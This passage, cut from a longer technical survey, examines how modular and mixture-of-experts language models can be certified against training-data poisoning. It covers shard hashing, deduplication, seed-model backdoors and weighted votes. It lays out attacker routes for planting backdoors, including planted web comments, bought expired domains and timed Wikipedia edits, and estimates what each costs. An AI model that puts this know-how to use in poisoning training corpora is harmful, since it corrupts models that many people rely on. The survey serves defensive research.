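where the sum covers the k experts with the highest scores, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights wᵢ come from the scores. During training each expert competed only with the public one, so Shi and colleagues subtract a constant from each private expert's score. The token then goes to that expert only if it beats the public expert by a margin.

The public model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Seven sets of text stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The assembled model had 37 billion parameters and used four of its eight experts for each token.

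The developer can remove an owner's data without any training by deleting the owner's expert and its row in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. In an optional last stage, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer tunes all the router's rows together on those documents. This raised the average benchmark score by about a point, but it also adjusts each row to other experts that may later be removed. A developer who wants exact removal would need to skip this stage or repeat it without the departing owner.

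*FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the design to low-rank experts, which are add-ons that hold a compressed change to the public model. Smaller experts would make it more practical to have many of them, which a large radius requires.

A FlexOlmo expert adds its output to the token's internal vector instead of casting a vote. That vector then passes through all the later layers, so one expert can influence everything that follows. This is convenient for building a capable model, but it sets no limit on the damage a poisoned expert can do.

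### Deleting a known item and withstanding an unknown one

Li and colleagues, Bourtoule and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all offer a guarantee about deletion. This guarantee is easy to mistake for one against poisoning because both compare the actual model with one that never saw certain data.

Exact deletion produces the same distribution of models as training without the deleted items. Someone has to specify those items first, and deleting them may completely change the model's answers. A certificate requires no such list and guarantees that one particular answer would stay the same.

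Suppose a model has three experts, covering law, medicine and code, all trained from an unpoisoned seed model. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. After training on clean data, the medical expert answers "4 grams", while the other two guess "2 grams" and "10 grams". The system gives nearly all the weight to the medical expert, so it answers correctly.

An attacker adds one document to the medical data, and in the worst case the medical expert, and therefore the system, outputs "40 grams". Later the developer finds the document, removes it and retrains the medical expert from the seed model with the same settings. The new expert is exactly the one that clean training would have produced, and the system outputs "4 grams" again. Deletion completely removed the document's effect, but the radius was zero even before the attack because a single document could change the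 answer.

A vote among the three experts would not help, because each gives a different answer and the winner would have no lead. If all three had known the dose, the vote would have been 3 to 0 and the radius 1. Deletion requires only isolation, so the procedure would be the same in both cases, but a positive radius also requires redundancy and a vote.

A certificate doesn't provide deletion either. Suppose all three experts know the dose and the attacker's document corrupts one of them. The vote is still 2 to 1 for the right answer, as certified. But the document remains in the training data, and the corrupted expert may repeat private text from it or mislead users on a question the other two can't answer.

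Muresanu and colleagues suggest connecting the two ideas through a hypothetical training method that could check whether removing an item would change the final model and, if not, "unlearn by doing nothing". A certificate gives something similar for a single answer, which would stay the same if any k items turned out to be bad and were deleted.

SISA comes closest to having both guarantees because it already takes a vote among isolated models, but two details prevent it from having both. First, its developers shuffled the data before dividing it evenly, so inserting one item could change which shards the others go to. Second, deletion only requires retraining to produce the same distribution of models, while a certificate requires a model whose shard is unchanged to come out exactly the same. If a hash function assigns the items and the random seeds are fixed, SISA becomes Levine and Feizi's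 method with slices added.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of removing an expert from a branch-train-merge ensemble. They tested an ensemble of eight experts, each with 125 million parameters, on each domain, first with all the experts and then without the expert for that domain. They repeated this for five seed models trained on different data.

| Data for the seed model | Perplexity with all experts | Rise after removing the domain's expert |
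|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 11.9 |
| C4 (web pages) | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| StackOverflow | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 13.6 |

A large rise in this test is a success, because it means the system has lost much of its knowledge of the domain. The rise was smallest when the seed model had already trained on all eight domains, as one would expect if the seed model, and so every remaining expert, kept some of that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore guarantee removal only if the seed corpus did not include the domain's data. They also note that domains may overlap. For example, a news article pasted into a Reddit thread would survive the removal of the news expert.

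Perplexity alone cannot prove that a document's influence has been removed, since a model may get worse at a domain overall and still respond to one trigger. The guarantee comes from training the experts on separate data. The same perplexity results are discouraging for voting, because they indicate that the other seven experts were poor substitutes for the missing one.

### When the defender finds the poison later

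Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly left poisoning out of their study because, they argued, a defender only has to undo the harm to the model's accuracy, which is a weaker requirement than exact deletion. SISA should therefore be more than sufficient for cleaning up a poisoned model, provided the defender knows which items to delete.

A small experiment outside language modelling supports this. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) describes models that locate faults in electrical transformers from sensor readings, some of which were corrupt. Removing the corrupt readings raised accuracy from 95.69% to 99.05% with two shards, and from 97.46% to 99.78% with an undivided model that was fully retrained. The researchers had corrupted the readings themselves, so they knew exactly which to remove.

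Exact deletion is also more dependable than the approximate methods that developers use when retraining is too expensive. In a test on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained a model on images altered to make one class hard to learn, then tried several ways of removing the influence of those images. When they made small changes to the parameters, the models produced by two popular shortcuts, influence functions and gradient ascent, behaved quite differently from one retrained without the images. A third, fine-tuning, came closer.

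How much the developer has to retrain depends on where the poison is. If the 250 documents of the gibberish attack were scattered at random over 20 shards, they would almost certainly hit every shard, and the developer would have to retrain everything. With 1,000 shards, they would hit about 22% of them. If the documents all came from one website and the developer had split the data by source, the developer would have to retrain only one expert. Branch-train-merge and FlexOlmo therefore suit this kind of cleanup better than random shards do.

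They also let a developer act before knowing which documents are bad. Someone who has discovered a trigger can switch off the experts one at a time to see which one's removal stops the backdoor. With eight experts, this takes eight tests and no training. The developer can then leave that expert out while searching its data, though the model will be weaker in that domain. If the backdoor still works whichever expert is off, the poison may be in the seed or public model, or in more than one expert's data.

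Finding only some of the poisoned documents may be enough to stop an attack, but this isn't guaranteed. If the developer finds 200 of the 250 gibberish documents, exact deletion produces the model that would have resulted if the training data had contained only the other 50. Even 100 were too few to create the backdoor in this attack, so it would probably disappear. But another attack might need fewer, and deletion doesn't help if nobody discovers the backdoor.

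### Modular models without separate data

Some models are trained as a whole but divide their knowledge among parts that can be used or removed separately. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) presents one such model, a mixture of experts trained on 1 trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts. One processes every token, and a router chooses among the other 127.

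In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts separately for each token, and the experts tend to specialize in features such as prepositions or proper names. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, which the router picks by averaging its scores for each expert over those tokens. Documents on similar subjects come to share experts, so groups of experts specialize in subjects such as health or US politics without anyone labelling the documents.

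Users who need only one subject can keep a quarter of the experts and lose about 1 percentage point of accuracy on it, or keep an eighth and lose about 3 points. An ordinary mixture of experts loses 10 points with a quarter of its experts and 15 with an eighth.

EMO looks much like FlexOlmo from the outside, but it does not isolate the effects of its training data. A poisoned page about medicine changes the experts in its pool, and also the router, the attention layers and the expert that processes every token. Removing the health experts would make the model worse at medicine without undoing the page's effect on the rest of the model. The EMO paper suggests switching off groups of experts as future work, to control what a model can do, but does not claim that this would delete any data. It also argues that fixed domains such as FlexOlmo's restrict what a model can learn. However, a certificate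 depends on a fixed rule about which data each expert may see.

The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) controls which parameters a document can change during training, but only for labelled documents. The researchers wanted to confine dangerous knowledge to a small, dedicated part of the network and then delete that part.

| Document | Dedicated parameters | Other parameters |
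|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Change | Stay fixed |
| Labelled as another topic | Switched off | Change |
| Unlabelled | Change | Change |

The last row is there because no classifier finds every dangerous document. The team hoped that unlabelled documents on the target topic would still mostly change the dedicated parameters, since those already held the relevant knowledge. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the dedicated parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, and here it was about 0.7%. For this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%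 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

The removal also held up well in a second experiment, on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and biology. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

If a leakage of 2% applied to backdoors, an attacker who needs 250 documents would have to insert 12,500. That would be a real obstacle, but the 2% is an average for ordinary Spanish stories. An attacker could write poison that resembles harmless English text, and it would change the ordinary parameters in the normal way. Even the labelled Spanish stories were not fully isolated, because both languages could change the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. A certificate would require exactly zero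 leakage for every document an attacker could write.

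## Whether one poison stays inside one expert

Poison can reach several experts even if each trains on a separate shard. An attacker can put poison into many shards, and a single document can change something all the experts share, such as the tokenizer or the seed model. The guarantee therefore depends on what the developer counts as one change and on everything that happens to the data before the experts start training.

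### What counts as one change

The developer has to give the hash function a key for each document. The key could be the document's text, the domain name of its website, or the name of the data source that supplied it. Documents with the same key go to the same shard, so the budget k is measured in keys.

Suppose an attacker wants to insert 250 pages, enough for the gibberish backdoor. The attacker could publish them all on one website, or publish one page on each of 250 websites. The table shows how many keys each option would affect, and how many experts would have to agree unanimously (2k + 1) to certify an answer against it.

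| Hash key | 250 pages on one site | One page on each of 250 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Document text | 250 keys, 501 experts | 250 keys, 501 experts |
| Website | 1 key, 3 experts | 250 keys, 501 experts |
| Data source | 1 key, 3 experts | 1 key, 3 experts, if one web crawl supplies all the pages |

Hashing by data source looks like the best way to keep a poison inside one expert, but there are few large sources to split. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One expert would train on nearly all the data, and the others on too little to outvote it. Hashing by source makes more sense for a group of large data owners, as in FlexOlmo, where the main worry is that one of them is dishonest or has been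 hacked.

Hashing by website is a good defense when the attacker controls whole sites, which can be cheap to buy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the images later. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. At roughly $10 per domain, that is about six websites. A certificate that counts poisoned websites would need only 13 unanimous models to cover six, whereas one that counts poisoned images would have to cover 40,000. The team found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

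The website key gives no such advantage against someone who writes on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid attacking real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies with short question-and-answer pairs, then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three filters then passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

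0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page doesn't accept comments. An attacker who already had a list of pages that accept them would need to post about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do. The real number may be higher, because some sites block bots in ways that don't show up in a saved page, and other developers filter differently.

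Comments are also harder to defend against than new pages. A comment alters a page that was already in the corpus, so if the hash key is the page's text, each comment is a rewrite and counts as two changes. 250 comments would therefore count as 500 changes, and the defender would need 1,001 unanimous experts. Hashing the page's web address instead keeps the edited page in its old shard and brings the count back to 250. Levine and Feizi's defence against changed labels similarly assigns each image to a shard without looking at its label. A developer could also strip comments during text extraction, as Graf and colleagues suggest. This would prevent poisoning through comments entirely, and since it treats each page separately, it would not affect isolation.

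Researchers have built certificates against malicious contributors in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model without handing over their data. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trained several models on random subsets of clients and combined their predictions by vote. On MNIST, the vote was provably correct for 88% of the test digits even if 20 of the 1,000 clients were malicious. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, added a version with disjoint groups of clients, which is the closest match to voting among shards. In both papers, k is the number of malicious clients, however much bad data each one holds.

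*CARVY-FL* (2026) points out that assigning clients to groups by hash may give some groups an unrepresentative mix of data. It instead arranges the clients so that each group is diverse, which widens the margin of the vote. A developer might want to do the same with websites, but if the arrangement depends on everyone's data, one malicious site could cause others to change shards, and the proof would have to account for those moves as well.

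There is also a theoretical reason to keep track of who supplied what. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, considered multiple sources with the same number of examples each, where an adversary may rewrite a fraction α of the sources. If the learner pools the data, then in some cases the adversary has a better than 1 in 20 chance of keeping the error above α/(8(1 − α)), however much data there is. With a fifth of the sources corrupt, that is about 3%. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a learner that uses information about which source each example came from can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, given enough data per source. It keeps a source only if models would perform similarly on it and on at least half of the others, then trains on the sources it kept. An earlier method by Konstantinov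 and Lampert also needed a subset of data known to be clean.

Adding more sources does not make up for small ones. The error can stay above α/(8m) however large N is, so each source needs more data, much as each shard in a vote has to be large enough to train a competent model. The theorem bounds average error but does not certify any particular answer. It also assumes that honest sources all draw from the same distribution, which websites plainly don't. A test of this kind would flag both a legal archive and a cooking forum as corrupt, even if both were honest.

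### Copies and near-copies

Text on the web often gets copied by people who have nothing to do with the attacker. If an attacker publishes one false article and 40 other sites republish it, the corpus gains 41 documents. Because the certificate compares datasets, it has to cover all 41 changes, whoever made the copies, and this takes 83 unanimous experts. Hashing by text would send identical copies to the same shard, but each site usually adds its own header or date, and one different character is enough to change the hash. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) describes the same difficulty for privacy, where a guarantee may limit the effect of each item and still allow many near-duplicates to have a large combined effect.

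One remedy is to delete duplicates across the whole corpus before splitting it, but whether one document stays then depends on which others are present. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. The team's deduplication software treated any two images with a similarity score of 0.9 or above as duplicates. The team made 256 altered versions of one target image, designed to score about 0.9 against the target but only about 0.81 (0.9 squared) against each other. The software found no duplicates among them when the target was absent, but counted them all as duplicates of the target when it was present. As a result, two datasets that had differed in one image differed in 256 after deduplication.

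Deduplication broke a mathematical guarantee. The team trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much one training item can change the probability of any outcome, roughly to a factor of e^ε. The training method guaranteed ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7. For the whole system, including deduplication, the team measured an ε of at least 7.5, a factor of about 1,800. The proof for the training step was correct, but it applied to the deduplicated dataset, not the one the developer had collected.

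A vote could fail in the same way. Developers often remove long passages that appear in more than one document. If the software deletes every copy, an attacker could publish one page made of passages copied from 300 clean pages, and all 300 would lose text. Losing a paragraph would probably do each expert little harm. But the one inserted page would have changed the training data of up to 300 experts, and the proof has to assume that any of them might change its vote.

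The developer can make deduplication safe by assigning documents to shards first and then removing duplicates only within each shard. Copies in different shards would remain, so the developer might also assign shards using a key that near-copies tend to share. One candidate is MinHash, which hashes every five-word sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. If two documents have 95% of their combined sequences in common, their smallest values match with a probability of about 0.95. Around 38 of the 40 republished articles would then join the original in its shard. An attacker could still write 40 different versions, but that would use 40 units of the budget.

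None of this would do much against planted comments. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, deduplicating whole documents did not affect how many poisoned pages survived, presumably because the rest of each page was different.

### What the experts share before training

Levine and Feizi require that a document's shard depend only on the document itself. A similar rule has to apply to every step before sharding. How each step processes a document may depend on the document's content and on things the attacker cannot change, but not on the rest of the corpus.

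| Shared component | How one document could affect every expert | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | It tips a count that decides which strings become tokens | Build the tokenizer from trusted text, then freeze it |
| Quality filter | It enters the filter's training examples, or shifts a cut-off such as "the best 10%" | Use a filter trained on trusted examples, with a fixed cut-off |
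| Deduplication | It causes the removal of similar text from other shards | Deduplicate within each shard |
| Mixture weights | It changes the measured size or usefulness of a domain, and so how often training samples each domain | Set the proportions in advance |
| Cluster centres | It shifts a centre, and documents near a boundary move to another expert | Compute the centres from trusted text, then freeze them |

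Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If two pairs are one count apart when only one place is left, a single document can change which pair is added, and every expert's text will then be split into tokens slightly differently. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, contains Reddit usernames such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to frequent repetition in the training data. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's data can produce "glitch tokens", which make the model's output fail.

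The two branch-train-merge studies avoided this dependence by reusing GPT-2's vocabulary. Neither computed a certificate, and one would not have covered poison in the text used to build that vocabulary. But the vocabulary was fixed in 2019, so nobody can alter it now. Reusing an old version of any shared component gives similar protection.

Cluster centres are also easier to protect than they look. Gururangan and colleagues computed theirs from 384,000 of the 393 million documents in C4, a corpus of web pages. A randomly placed document had about a 0.1% chance of being in that sample, and an attacker with 250 documents had about a 22% chance of getting at least one in. Once the centres were fixed, no document affected which cluster another was assigned to. If the team had computed the centres from trusted text, the clustering would have met Levine and Feizi's rule. Even then, forcing the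 clusters to be equal in size across the whole corpus would have broken the rule, because a new document could push another out of a full cluster.

Filters meant to catch poison can break isolation. Many look for groups of suspiciously similar examples, so one example can affect whether others stay. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with FoolsGold, a federated-learning defence that reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other. They added a client of their own and, by watching whether the model learned from it, could tell with 85% accuracy whether a particular client was taking part. A developer who runs a filter like this over the whole corpus, as extra protection on top of the vote, may void the certificate, but running it separately in each shard would be safe.

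One poison could also affect several experts through settings chosen by experiment. Li and colleagues picked their learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, after a large search. If a developer runs such a search on the corpus that needs protection, one document could in principle change the setting chosen for every expert, a problem the developer can avoid by fixing the setting beforehand.

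Careful engineering can mostly prevent these leaks. The seed model is harder to deal with, because its purpose is to give every expert the benefit of the same data.

### Poison in the seed model

A document in the seed's training data can affect every vote. Suppose nine experts inherit a backdoor from their seed, and it survives their separate training. On a prompt with the trigger, all nine give the attacker's answer, so the radius is 4, the largest possible. The certificate correctly guarantees that no four changes to the experts' shards would have altered that answer, but it covers only data added after branching.

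Some backdoors outlast later training on clean data, as the file-path attack did. Graf and colleagues cite another example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the corpus. Their own attack taught models to prefer one brand over another, and its effect mostly faded. With the same share of poison, their largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Experts train for much longer than this fine-tuning, which may weaken a backdoor further, but a certificate can't rely on that.

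Branch-train-merge can also spread poison after the seed phase. When Li and colleagues scaled up to 64 domains, they added the experts in four batches. They trained the seed on the pooled data of the first batch and started later experts from weighted averages of existing ones. One document in the first batch could therefore influence all 64 experts. A document in the second batch could influence its own expert and, through the averages, experts in the third and fourth batches. A developer would have to start every expert from the original seed to keep them isolated.

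Li and colleagues varied how much of a fixed amount of computation went to the seed, the training that all experts share, and found that about 40–60% worked best overall. The results changed little between 20% and 80%, and even 10% was a strong improvement over no seed.

They also compared the five seed corpora from the expert-removal test, again with 125-million-parameter experts and half of the computation spent on the seed. The table gives average perplexity over the experts' eight training domains and eight new ones.

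| Seed corpus | All 16 domains | Eight new domains |
|---|---|---|
| All eight training domains | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Wikipedia | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| C4 (web pages) | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| StackOverflow | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| JavaScript code | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| Ordinary single model, for comparison | 22.7 | 25.5 |

Using a seed trained only on Wikipedia made the ensemble half a point worse, and even with a seed trained only on JavaScript, the ensemble still outperformed an ordinary model. Li and colleagues suggested keeping harmful text out of the seed corpus so that removing an expert would remove its domain more completely. Curation might also work against poison. If the seed corpus is small enough to vet thoroughly, the certificate can cover the rest of the training data.

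However, in another experiment at this size in the same study, experts with no seed phase reached a perplexity of 20.8. That is better than with the StackOverflow or JavaScript seeds and only 0.3 worse than with the Wikipedia seed, and results for the same set-up differed by about 0.2 between the two experiments. So it is not clear that the narrow seeds helped at all. In larger models, a seed trained on all eight domains clearly helped, lowering perplexity from 16.9 to 15.0 at 750 million parameters and from 15.6 to 14.6 at 1.3 billion. Li and colleagues did not try narrow seeds at those sizes, so these results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the seed were trained only on a vetted corpus.

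Skipping the seed phase would remove the shared data completely. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ensemble trained without a seed phase still had a lower perplexity than the ordinary model, 15.6 compared with 16.3. But skipping it would also rule out averaging the experts into one model, because averaging experts trained without a seed phase gave perplexities in the thousands.

Because the seed phase used half of the computation, 89% of the tokens behind each expert came from data that all the experts share. The seed phase ran on all the processors, while each of the eight experts later ran on an eighth of them, so each expert added only 1 token of its own for every 8 the seed trained on. Cutting the seed phase to 10% of the computation would lower the shared portion to about 47% with eight experts. With 501 experts, the shared portion would still be 98%, because each expert would train on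 so few tokens of its own.

FlexOlmo relies on shared data even more than the eight-expert ensemble does. It uses 1 trillion public tokens and 50 billion per expert, so about 95% of the tokens behind each expert are public. In a later version, Shi and colleagues started from a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, which raises the share to almost 99%. The public text came from DCLM, a corpus built entirely from Common Crawl, which contains the kind of pages where Graf and colleagues tested their planted comments. Shi and colleagues also selected the news and creative-writing sets from DCLM page by page. A single website could therefore supply pages to the public model and to two experts, even though no document was in more than one set.

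Nobody can check a trillion tokens by hand, and even a much smaller corpus needs care. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month and copies its articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when an article would be copied. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a moderator reverted it minutes later. The researchers proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. If 10% still got through, an attacker who wanted 250 malicious edits in the snapshot would have to make about 2,500. This would make poisoning harder, but a developer still couldn't assume that the seed is clean.

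The other difficulty is finding enough data for the seed phase. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 140 billion training tokens, by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A seed phase a tenth that size would need 14 billion, but English Wikipedia has only a few billion. The developer would have to add other sources that an attacker is unlikely to have touched, such as old books, court records or web archives from before anyone had much reason to poison them.

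A compromise would be to train several seeds on separate data. Suppose three seeds each produce three experts, and all nine give the right answer. One poisoned document in a seed's corpus could change three votes, leaving the right answer ahead by 6 to 3. A second, in another seed's corpus, could reverse the vote to 3 to 6. The answer would therefore have a radius of 1 against poison in the seed data and 4 against poison in the experts' own data. However, each seed would learn from only a third of the shared text.

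A small or divided seed may harm a vote more than the perplexity results suggest, because Li and colleagues measured weighted ensembles. In those, one knowledgeable expert can be enough. In a vote, experts also have to answer questions outside their own domains, and much of what they know about those comes from the seed.

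## Specialized experts and the redundancy a vote needs

A vote gives the largest certified radius when any expert could replace any other, but branch-train-merge benefits when each expert has learned something the others haven't. Better engineering can fix most leaks between shards, but it can't remove this conflict, because specialization is a large part of what makes separate training worthwhile.

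### Random splits and domain splits

The hash function in a certified vote in effect splits the corpus at random. Li and colleagues compared their own method with random splits. They pooled their eight domains, divided the text at random into eight parts, and otherwise trained as before, with half of the computation used for a shared seed. The table gives the average perplexity over 16 domains (lower is better).

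| Parameters per model | Eight domain experts | One ordinary model | Eight experts on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 19.8 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| 350 million | 16.7 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 750 million | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.6 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

At the largest size, the random ensemble's perplexity was 29% higher than the domain experts' and 16% higher than a single model's. The two ensembles had the same number of experts and the same amount of training, and differed only in which documents went to which expert.

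Counting the seed phase, each expert in either ensemble trained on about 56% as much text as the ordinary model. A domain expert compensates by concentrating on one kind of text. An expert trained on a random split has to learn every kind from less text, and averaging eight of these experts did not make up the difference. Li and colleagues speculate that this is because the models make correlated errors. Averaging helps when models fail on different words, since the others can then correct each model's errors, but models trained on similar samples tend to fail on the same words.

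Correlated errors hurt accuracy, but they don't reduce the radius. If all eight models make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and the mistake has a radius of 3. Their similarity helps the certificate when they all choose the right word. Perplexity is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a vote would work. Li and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities, and that average can be poor even when the experts agree on the most likely next word. Even so, a developer who chose the random split would run eight models and get worse predictions than from one.

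Gururangan and colleagues found the same thing when they assigned web documents to random clusters instead of clusters of similar text. The ensemble trained on random clusters did worse than a single model, and the gap widened as the number of clusters grew. This is a bad sign for certificates, which may need hundreds of shards.

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) divided a web corpus into 16 clusters and trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, first together and then separately. At large budgets, ordinary pretraining needed up to 50 times as much data to reach the same loss as these models. The best share of training to do jointly also shrank as the budget grew, so developers of larger models have a reason to share proportionally less.

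The Apple team also ran a small experiment to isolate the effect of overlap. They generated two phone books, each with 80,000 random names and 22-digit numbers, and had a transformer with 12.9 million parameters memorize them. They varied both how many entries the books shared and when the model split into two copies, one for each book.

When the books were identical, it was always better to keep training one model than to split it. When they shared half of their entries or none, and training time was limited, average accuracy was highest if the model was split into two copies after 20–40% of the training. One model was too small to memorize both books, but two copies could each memorize one. This division would ruin a vote, because when the books don't overlap, nothing trains either copy to retain the other's numbers after the split, and the two could seldom agree on a number.

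### A few experts do most of the work

When an ensemble has specialized experts, only a few of them matter for any given text. In c-BTM, two or four experts perform about as well as the full set. Gururangan and colleagues found that the closest expert alone still beat an ordinary model, even when it was one of 128 and so held less than 1% of the ensemble's parameters.

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their ensemble of 64 experts, where the top eight did nearly as well as the full set. On IMDB film reviews, the expert on film and television reviews had a weight of 0.66, and the next highest, the expert on book reviews, had 0.11. The weights were more even on texts that no single expert covered. For US Congress bills, the three highest weights were 0.21 for the expert on Supreme Court opinions, 0.13 for the one on general web text and 0.11 for the one on a question-and-answer site.

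A vote gives every expert the same weight. Gururangan and colleagues did not test a vote, but they measured the effect of raising c-BTM's temperature, T, which makes the weights more even. For three experts at squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 1 changes the weights from about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28.

The next table gives the perplexity of a model with 32 clusters, trained on 84 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 13.82.

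| Temperature | Closest 2 experts | Closest 8 experts | All 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.16 | 13.00 | 13.01 |
| 0.3 | 13.17 | 13.27 | 13.78 |
| 1 | 13.30 | 13.89 | 15.04 |

With sharp weights, the number of experts hardly matters, because the distant ones receive almost no weight. With flat weights, each additional expert makes the predictions worse, and the full ensemble performs worse than the ordinary model. Gururangan and colleagues speculate that experts on unrelated clusters interfere. When they tested each of the 32 experts on every cluster, each cluster's own expert always did best. Some experts did reasonably well on other clusters, especially those trained on everyday prose with common words such as "just", "like" and "love". Others, such as the expert on phones and apps, did poorly on every cluster but their own.

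The results are more encouraging for simple classification. On six tasks, such as sorting news by topic or judging whether a review is positive, a model with 16 clusters was right 65.4% of the time with only its closest expert and 69.9% with all 16, so the other experts improved accuracy. However, the seed model alone scored 65.3%, and the experts probably got most of their shared ability from it.

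### Why a vote fails on mathematics

Shi and colleagues scored the public model and FlexOlmo's seven specialized models separately, and the results show which questions have enough capable voters. The mathematics column combines two sets of problems. The general-knowledge column is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, where guessing would score 25.

| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Scientific literature |
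|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 8.2 | 55.9 | 48.1 |
| Math | 53.1 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| Code | 6.0 | 29.5 | 48.0 |
| Educational text | 13.6 | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| News | 2.5 | 36.4 | 47.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.7 | 31.5 | 42.4 |
| Academic papers | 6.5 | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| Reddit | 2.5 | 56.1 | 32.7 |

The math expert solves 53.1% of the problems, and no other model solves more than 13.6%. If all eight voted, the math expert would usually be the only one with the right answer.

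These scores limit what a vote could certify. For a correct answer to have a radius of 1, it must lead by at least three votes, so at least two models besides the math expert must be right. The other seven models' scores add up to 41, so together they cast an average of 0.41 correct votes per problem. Even if those votes always came in pairs, the vote could certify correct answers to at most about 20% of the problems against a single poisoned document. The real share would almost certainly be lower.

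Averaging the models' probabilities helps only somewhat. When Shi and colleagues combined the two models with the highest weights, in the style of branch-train-merge, the result scored 23.1 on mathematics, less than half the math expert's own score.

General knowledge has more redundancy. The eight scores add up to 350, so a question gets 3.5 correct votes on average. But specialization has erased some of the knowledge the models shared. Each began as a copy of the public model, which scored 55.9. The score fell to 36.4 after training on news and to 29.5 after training on code, which is barely better than guessing. The models that still do well probably got much of their knowledge from the public data, which the certificate does not cover.

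Redundancy is much easier to find in fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a human preference dataset with an attack meant to insert a chosen topic into a model's answers. They compared one model with 1 billion parameters, tuned on all the data, with a vote among 20 copies, each tuned on a twentieth of it. At the lower of two randomness settings, the attack worked on the single model 35.7% of the time with Trump as the topic and 24.3% with Starbucks. It worked on the vote about 1.5% of the time for each topic.

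There was so much poison that every shard probably contained some, so the certificate gave no guarantee here. The vote may have worked because each copy generated text about the topic only some of the time, and a majority seldom did so at the same point in a sentence. The vote could produce sensible text only because every copy had already learned the language from the same pretraining.

### A certificate for weighted experts

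A developer can keep the specialized weights and still prove some guarantee against poisoning, as long as an attacker cannot change the weights. The argument behind the ordinary vote then extends to a weighted mixture.

Let expert j have weight wⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let pⱼ(v) be the probability it gives to token v. The system outputs the token with the highest weighted average. Call that token A, and let B be any rival. The gap between them is

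G = Σⱼ wⱼ × [pⱼ(A) − pⱼ(B)].

The difference in brackets is always between −1 and 1. In the worst case, a clean expert is certain of A and poisoning makes it certain of B, which takes the difference from 1 to −1. Corrupting expert j therefore lowers the gap by at most 2wⱼ. An attacker with k documents would go for the k experts with the largest weights, so A is safe if, for every rival B,

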